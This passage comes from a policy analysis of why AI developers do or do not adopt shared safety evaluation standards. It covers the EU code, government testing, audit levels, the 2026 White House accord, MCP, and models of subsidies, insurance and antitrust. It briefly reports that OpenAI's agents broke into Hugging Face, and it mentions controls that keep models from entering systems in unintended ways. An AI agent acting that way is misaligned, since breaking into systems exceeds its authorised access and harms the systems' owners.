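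In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings on each other's models, with each company running its own tests. Anthropic looked at behaviour such as flattery and willingness to help with misuse, while OpenAI looked at, among other things, how well Claude models resisted attempts to get around their rules. Felstead cites this pilot as an example of safety testing in which labs jointly develop and run standardised evaluations, but the two companies did not use a joint set of tests.

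The exchange therefore doesn't add to the uptake of a common test. It isn't a sign of tipping either, because both developers agreed to take part at the same time, and nothing suggests that either had waited to see how many others would join.

### A code backed by law

Far more companies have signed the European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies to developers of the most advanced models. They must write down how they will assess and limit severe risks, report on each such model to the EU's AI Office, and, with some exceptions, have outsiders evaluate the model. Signatories mainly share a procedure and a form of report, because the code doesn't prescribe one set of questions.

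By early August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law behind it.

That law is the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a few weeks after the code appeared. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Developers must obey the Act, and signing the code, which is voluntary, is a convenient way to show that they do. So the companies had a strong reason to sign in the same few weeks, even if none of them cared what the others did.

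The Act covers anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU, so there is no obvious group of large, unaffected developers for comparison. Meta is the closest thing to a test, because it stayed out even though it could see that most of its rivals had signed. Pressure from rivals' adoption was evidently not enough to outweigh Meta's objections, but we can't tell from a single refusal how strong that pressure was.

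xAI has adopted only the safety chapter of the code, so a single total of adopters would be wrong whether or not it included xAI. Signatories send their detailed safety reports to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how fully each company does what it signed up to.

### Outside testers and auditors

Developers have also agreed to let the US government test their models. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. Government testers get access to models before release, including versions with weaker safeguards, and can do some of the testing in classified settings.

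This gives five rivals the same tester, which is the closest thing to a common auditor they have agreed to. But it is a poor case for studying how a standard spreads, because the government led all five to agree, and an agreement to give access doesn't show which tests CAISI ran on a model or what it found.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) found that outside checking across the industry was voluntary, concentrated among a few developers and uneven in rigour. Most outside assessments relied on public information and products that anyone could use. When developers gave deeper access, they could substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

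Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for comparing audits. Lower-level audits mostly judge one system, while higher-level ones examine the whole organisation. They place the best existing practice at level 1 and propose level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

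The scale helps in counting how many developers have adopted serious auditing. If four of six developers have an outside assessor but three of those assessments fall short of level 1, counting all four as adopters would greatly overstate uptake. Some contributors work for organisations that test AI models and would gain from more auditing, but that gives them little reason to rate current practice so low, since it includes their own work.

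The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations that includes METR, has tried to reduce this unevenness. Its standard, AEF-1, dates from late 2025 and sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's access, its independence and what it can disclose. The evaluators wrote the standard, but they can't meet it alone, because a developer has to grant the access and accept the disclosure. Forum membership is therefore not evidence that developers have adopted AEF-1. Evidence of adoption would be a published evaluation that states which AEF-1 conditions it met, and the number of developers that have agreed to one.

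### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
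- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them

The two-page text creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord leaves open whether the steps will later become law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which raises questions of competition law.

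On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the dates listed in The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026).

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety |
| End of 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Make public a plan and schedule for technical safety controls |
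| End of January 2027 | Adopt "minimum internal standards" for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no binding completion date. The "minimum internal standards" are the closest thing to a standard agreed since September, but because they are internal, six companies could meet the deadline with six different sets of rules. Nothing in the list commits them to a common test, reporting format or threshold.

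A company could therefore keep every promise in the accord without adopting a shared evaluation standard. The six share a structure for oversight, which covers only one of the five parts of a standard, the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord's text does leave these points undefined.

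*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the six signatories had already put several of the accord's practices in place. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) makes a similar point and reports that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. We can credit the accord with a change only if we know what each company was doing beforehand. If four of the six already had an outside auditor of the required kind, having six by January would be a gain of two.

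Several events could have pushed all the companies towards an agreement at the same time. Newsday reports that in June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August, according to Fortune (2026), leading developers accepted a framework for government review that the administration doesn't plan to publish. Outsiders can't measure the uptake of that framework because they don't know which models it covers or what its thresholds are.

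The accord came together within days. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a state dinner the week before, where Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he pitched the idea at the dinner and then wrote the draft. No company had nearly enough time to watch another use the accord and decide to follow, so it looks much more like a deal among a few developers.

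Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, although both have made similar commitments elsewhere. The table compares eight large companies across five arrangements. A dash means the published lists or announcements don't name the company.

| Company | 2023 commitments | Frontier Model Forum | EU code, safety chapter (August 2025) | CAISI testing (by May 2026) | White House accord |
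|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| xAI | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Three of the totals are six, but each is for a different group of companies. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every column. A chart of the totals would suggest a stable bloc of adopters, when most of the companies join some arrangements and skip others. xAI is the accord's only signatory that hadn't made the 2023 commitments. The December announcement lists it under SpaceX, which now owns it, so a careless count could include it twice.

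Microsoft and Amazon are the companies to watch for signs that the accord is tipping. If one of them joins in 2027 because business customers have started asking for the audit its rivals have, that would be fairly good evidence that adoption by some companies makes others more willing to adopt. If it joins after another White House meeting, the cause will again be unclear.

More government pressure is likely. Semafor's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how to handle AI. It has commissioned a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Any recommendations will arrive just after the accord's January deadlines, so either the recommendations or the deadlines could help explain an increase in uptake next spring.

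The December commitments are so far only promises to act by future dates. Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January, which is weaker than a promise that they will. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the audits, so even if a company meets every deadline, outsiders may have little to record beyond the auditor's name.

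### A technical standard that rivals did take up

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows how adoption can go when a standard directly benefits the developers who adopt it. Anthropic released it in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, such as a company's files or calendar. OpenAI announced support for it in March 2025, and Google followed in April. Microsoft also built it into its products that spring. In December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a new foundation, set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, so that no single competitor would control it.

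A common protocol is appealing because it reduces the work of connecting AI products to tools. Without one, connecting five products to 200 tools takes up to 1,000 separate connectors. With a shared protocol, each product and each tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 205 implementations. A developer that joins late can use every connector that others have already built.

MCP adoption didn't need a critical mass of rivals to start either. Anthropic released MCP with ready-made connectors for popular services, so it was useful to people who used only Anthropic's products.

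The adoption dates for Anthropic's protocol fit tipping better than those for any safety standard. Companies adopted it in steps, months apart, and the number of connectors grew in between, so each newcomer had more to gain than the last. The dates don't prove tipping, though, because all these companies were launching AI agents in early 2025, and agents need tools. Each might independently have wanted a protocol at about that time, and Anthropic's was the one available.

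An evaluation standard lacks most of these advantages. A developer that adopts a shared safety test has to pay for computing power and staff time, and the results may show publicly that its model is worse than a competitor's. Supporting MCP improves a developer's product the same day and doesn't require it to publish anything embarrassing. Rivals' quick adoption of MCP therefore shows that competition alone doesn't prevent a common standard, but it is a poor guide to how quickly they would adopt a common test.

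MCP also succeeded without displacing anything its adopters valued. OpenAI could support it and keep its own way of connecting tools. A safety standard would be similar in this respect if it accepted results from developers' existing software rather than requiring them to abandon it.

### Has better tooling ever lowered uptake?

None of these cases shows better safety tooling followed by lower uptake of a shared evaluation standard. A case that did would need a tool that improved on a known date, adopter counts made the same way before and after, and some evidence of why developers left. No case has all of these, and most lack even a reliable count.

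Two apparent examples do not show that better safety tools reduce uptake of a shared standard. OpenAI stopped reporting its score on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, in February 2026 because it had found faults in the test, and it recommended a replacement. The test also measures programming skill, not safety. The number of companies making promises to the White House fell from fifteen in 2023 to six in 2026, but these were two different agreements, and nobody has suggested that better testing tools kept the other companies away.

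METR's move to Inspect reduced the use of Vivaria because Inspect was better. But Vivaria was METR's own software and Inspect is shared, so here better tooling increased the uptake of a shared tool. This is a single case, and METR is an evaluator, not an AI developer.

The lack of an example is weak evidence against the theory. In Lelarge and Bolot's model, uptake falls only if many agents already use the tool, and outsiders can't yet confirm that any shared safety test is that widely used among AI developers. The groups of adopters are also small. If a better tool gave each adopter a 10% chance of leaving, there would be an 81% chance that nobody left a group of two and a 53% chance that nobody left a group of six.

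The record is also short, since Inspect and AILuminate both date from 2024 and the accord's first deadline is still ahead. So far there is more evidence of the start-up problem than of free-riding. Developers readily sign general promises, but they have visibly made far less use of the parts that would make their results comparable, such as common questions and a common reporting format. A fair test of whether better tools reduce uptake would need a standard that most leading developers had used for several releases, publishing results each time, before the tools improved.

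## Choosing measures to raise uptake

If the main problem for shared evaluation standards is getting adoption started, a temporary measure may be enough. This could be a payment, a pledge or a legal requirement, but each changes a particular incentive and will do little if developers are staying out for some other reason.

### Temporary support

Suppose none of the six developers with costs from 3 to 8 has adopted a standard of quality *v* = 2, and nobody wants to go first. A government or foundation then offers each adopter a payment of 3, perhaps as computing credits or free auditor time. Each developer expects as many adopters as there were in the previous round. In the first round, the payment covers only the lowest cost, so one developer adopts. In the second, the payment and the expected benefit total 5, so three adopt. In the third, they total 9, so all six adopt. The payments can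 then stop, because the standard gives each adopter 12, which is more than the highest cost.

This push costs 30 in total. The funder could stop after the second round, having spent only 12, because three adopters are the critical mass and uptake would still reach six in the fourth round. Stopping early is risky, though, because if each developer counts only adopters other than itself, one of the three will leave when the payments end. The funder could also pay all six developers 8 each at the start, which would get them all to adopt at once for 48.

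Weber (2016), in *Facilitating adoption of Internet technologies and services with externalities via cost subsidization*, compares several such payment schemes and finds that speeding up adoption only sometimes conflicts with keeping total spending low. In a fictional case study, Weber has a start-up run a trial before choosing a subsidy, to estimate how much its users influence each other. Anyone funding a standard would want a similar estimate of how much developers influence each other's adoption.

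Dong and Wu prove that, in a large population, temporary support is enough if the standard can sustain itself. Their payment matches some or all of the benefit an adopter gets from existing users, so it is zero when there are none. In the six-developer example, full matching would raise *v* from 2 to 4. One volunteer would then be enough to start adoption, but without one, adoption would stay at zero. A flat payment is therefore better for a standard that nobody uses. As real-world evidence that temporary support can have a lasting effect, Dong and Wu cite Crouzet and colleagues, who found that a brief cash shortage in India permanently raised the use of electronic payments.

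A weak standard can appear to succeed while developers are being paid to adopt it. With *v* = 1, a payment of 3 also brings in all six developers eventually, but uptake falls back to zero when the payment stops. Adoption also drifts back in Weber's model if users don't affect each other. Before spending anything, a funder should ask whether the developer with the highest cost would stay without payment if all the others had joined.

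### When support has to continue

Free-riding calls for permanent support. In the earlier example, customers and regulators spare adopters after a rival's disaster, tools are perfect, and following the standard costs 10% of a developer's stake in the industry. Four of the six developers adopt without payments. The last to join would save only 4% of its stake by doing so, so bringing in everyone takes a payment of 6%. When the payments end, two developers leave because the danger that made the standard worth following has gone.

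The two non-adopters each lose 7.8% of their stake on average, or 15.7% between them, while adopting would cost them 20%. The developers as a group are therefore better off with four adopters. Paying permanently for full adoption is worthwhile only if a disaster would also harm outsiders by more than about half of one developer's stake. The kinds of harm that safety evaluations are meant to prevent seem likely to exceed that.

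### Agreements that wait for enough signatures

Developers don't need money to remove the risk of moving first. Each can sign a promise to follow the standard once a minimum number of developers have signed. If too few sign, none of them has to follow it.

A minimum of four adopters is safe for every developer, whoever else signs, because with *v* = 2 four adopters get 8 each, which covers even the highest cost. With a minimum of three, the developers with costs of 7 and 8 could be bound to a standard worth only 6. A minimum of six is also safe, but it gives every developer a veto. If each developer independently has an 80% chance of signing, all six sign only 26% of the time, while at least four sign 90% of the time. If developers count only the other adopters, the safe minimum rises to five, which they reach 66% of the time.

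Having few developers helps because each can see that its own signature may bring the agreement into force. Six companies' model reports are also easy to check for broken promises.

Agreements to slow down AI development are harder to keep than agreements to adopt a testing standard with strong network benefits. In Gan's model of three racing labs, if one slows to the pace of a common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would bring. But a voluntary promise by all three to slow down wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. With the testing standard, each of the six developers would lose by leaving once all of them follow it, so the agreement only has to get them all to adopt it.

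It won't work against free-riding. In the example above, the two developers that stay out lose 7.8% of their stake on average, which is less than the 10% they would give up by signing. They might sign if refusing meant that nobody adopted, since they would then lose 21.7%, but they know the other four would adopt anyway.

### Mandates and conditions

A legal mandate can raise uptake whether developers are waiting for each other or free-riding. But if the law names one version of the tests, every developer may keep running it long after models have learned the answers, and the results will be worth little even with uptake at 100%. A safer mandate would require whichever version a named body currently maintains and include checks on how developers run it.

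Institutions can also set conditions without a law. Navaie's proposal of July 2026 contains eight principles for AI safety research and a scoring rubric for publication venues, funders and laboratories. If a conference scores papers against the principles, following them helps to get a paper accepted whatever other researchers do, so nobody is at a disadvantage for going first. The proposal also has four levels of disclosure, to allow for dangerous or commercially confidential material. In a trial on eight papers, agreement in scoring was 0.79, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, which is encouraging for such a small sample.

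However, conditions may shift the coordination problem from developers to the institutions that set them. A conference that demands more than its rivals can lose papers to them, just as a strict certifier can lose applicants to a lenient one. Conditions work best when the institution is hard to avoid, like a large government buyer. They are also safer than a temporary payment if nobody knows whether free-riding is the problem, because the institution can keep them in place as long as it wants.

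Insurers could set conditions too. Trout collects cases in which they have enforced safety codes, audited their clients and paid for safety research. In other cases, insurers underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with each other, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information.

Insurance can even lower uptake, because a company that can pass on its losses has less reason to prevent them. Suppose only the developer at fault suffers from a disaster, and following the standard reduces its expected loss by 2% of its stake. If all six developers insure each other in full and pay equal premiums, each bears a sixth of its own expected loss, so the benefit of following the standard falls to about 0.3% of its stake. To prevent this, the insurer would have to require the standard or charge non-adopters more.

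Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers, for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Trout doesn't expect one to appear on its own, and proposes a narrow insurance mandate that would also stop a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. A single insurer could help uptake because it would ask for one set of tests, whereas competing insurers might each accept a different set. But if it chose a poor test, developers would have no other insurer to turn to.

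### Legal protection for audited developers

A government could instead protect developers from lawsuits if they pass an audit. This would probably raise uptake, but it could also lead adopters to oppose better tests.

The developer in the earlier example pays 1 to run a test, gains 10 by passing, loses 40 by failing, and has a 30% chance of a serious flaw in its model. If an undetected flaw would later cost it 50 in damages, the test's sensitivity doesn't affect its decision. In a second version of the example, a law shields any developer that passes.

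| Share of flaws the test catches | Gain from testing, no protection | Gain from testing, protected if it passes | Models that pass with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 16.5 | 15% |
| 80% | 9 | 12 | 6% |

Protection gives the developer more reason to take either test. It also gives the developer a new reason to prefer the blunter test and to avoid looking privately for further flaws. People harmed by a flaw the test missed can't recover their losses.

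One remedy is to protect only developers that pass the sharper test. The developer would then gain 12 from that test and 9 from the blunter one. But lawmakers would have to raise the requirement whenever tests improved, probably over the objections of companies used to the old one. Protection would also do little to attract a developer whose possible liabilities far exceed its assets, since bankruptcy already limits what it can lose.

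### What competitors may agree on

Most of these measures require competitors to talk to each other. US courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying work on standards.

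Felstead examines four kinds of antitrust concern: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information. Developers can share test questions, software and a reporting format without doing any of the first three. Exchanging information needs more care, because results for an unreleased model can show rivals what its developer is about to sell. An outside auditor could hold those results until the model's release. Each company should set its own release threshold, since a common one could count as restricting output.

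Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring as saying that the White House accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. Companies discussing test formats could easily end up discussing launch dates. Six large companies could also write a standard that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord, but oversight doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law.

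Company lawyers have other reasons to be nervous. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a case filed in September that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that his team wanted to make sure AI companies didn't break the rules on sharing information and collaborating.

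The companies have mainly asked for help with slowing down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" implies that they wanted to keep competitors out. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, describes an attempt to get an exemption through Congress. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

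A testing standard probably doesn't need an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about a harder case, in which competitors agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption even in that case, though many wanted official guidance. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under current law, but another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

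A third expert doubted that the authorities are allowed to weigh safety benefits against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. If that is right, developers shouldn't defend a joint test on safety grounds alone. A better argument is that comparable results help customers choose between competing models.

Felstead notes that the Justice Department and the FTC's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors represented their position only until 2024. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, has urged the agencies to issue new guidance that covers safety testing and standards. In the meantime, developers could ask the FTC for an advisory opinion on their planned standard, or ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge the plan. If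 developers still don't join after a favourable reply, they have a reason other than antitrust law for staying out.

### Advice for tool builders

People who build evaluation tools can raise uptake without negotiating with anyone. Their most useful step is to include the standard's reporting format in the tool, so that a developer that runs a private test already has a report it could publish.

Suppose a new tool raises the value of each developer's in-house testing by 2. If it does nothing else, the critical mass for the six developers with *v* = 2 rises from three to five. If it also fills in the agreed report, and this cuts the cost of following the standard by 3, the critical mass falls to two, even though in-house testing improves just as much.

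The report should record the settings that can change a score. Builders should change the version number whenever scoring changes, and let developers import results from their existing software. When a new version of the standard appears, the tool should keep as much of the old setup as possible.

Funding tools instead of paying adopters has a precedent. Weber mentions that the US Department of Homeland Security subsidised open-source software for DNSSEC, a security extension to the system that translates internet names into addresses, to encourage its adoption. Free software benefits every potential adopter, so the funder doesn't have to decide which companies deserve support. But it doesn't address a developer's fear of publishing a bad result. If that fear is the obstacle, many developers will use the tool but few will publish their results.

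### Matching the measure to the obstacle

| Main obstacle | Measure to try | How it can go wrong | Sign of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wants to go first | Temporary payment, or an agreement with a minimum number of signatories | The standard is too weak to sustain itself, or developers are free-riding | Adopters leave soon after payments end, or the agreement never gets enough signatures |
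| Developers free-ride on others' protection | Permanent payment or mandate | The standard needed only a start, so the later payments are wasted | Nobody leaves when the funder suspends payments |
| Customers don't ask for results | Conditions set by large buyers, funders or insurers | Developers can satisfy the condition with an easier test | Certificates multiply, mostly from lenient certifiers |
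| Developers fear failing in public | Time to fix flaws in confidence | Developers were staying out because their own tests are better | Few return, though their private results are good |
| Developers fear lawsuits | Legal protection tied to the current test | Protection continues after the test is out of date | Protected developers oppose or delay sharper versions |
| Antitrust law seems to forbid cooperation | Business review letter or advisory opinion | The law was an excuse or a minor worry | Nobody joins after a favourable reply |
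| Reporting takes too much work | Tools that produce the agreed report | The real obstacle was publication | Use of the tool rises, but published reports don't |

Anyone using several of these measures should introduce them one at a time where possible. Suppose a payment ends in the same month that a large buyer begins to require the standard. If all six developers then keep using the standard, the funder won't know whether they would have done so without the buyer's requirement.
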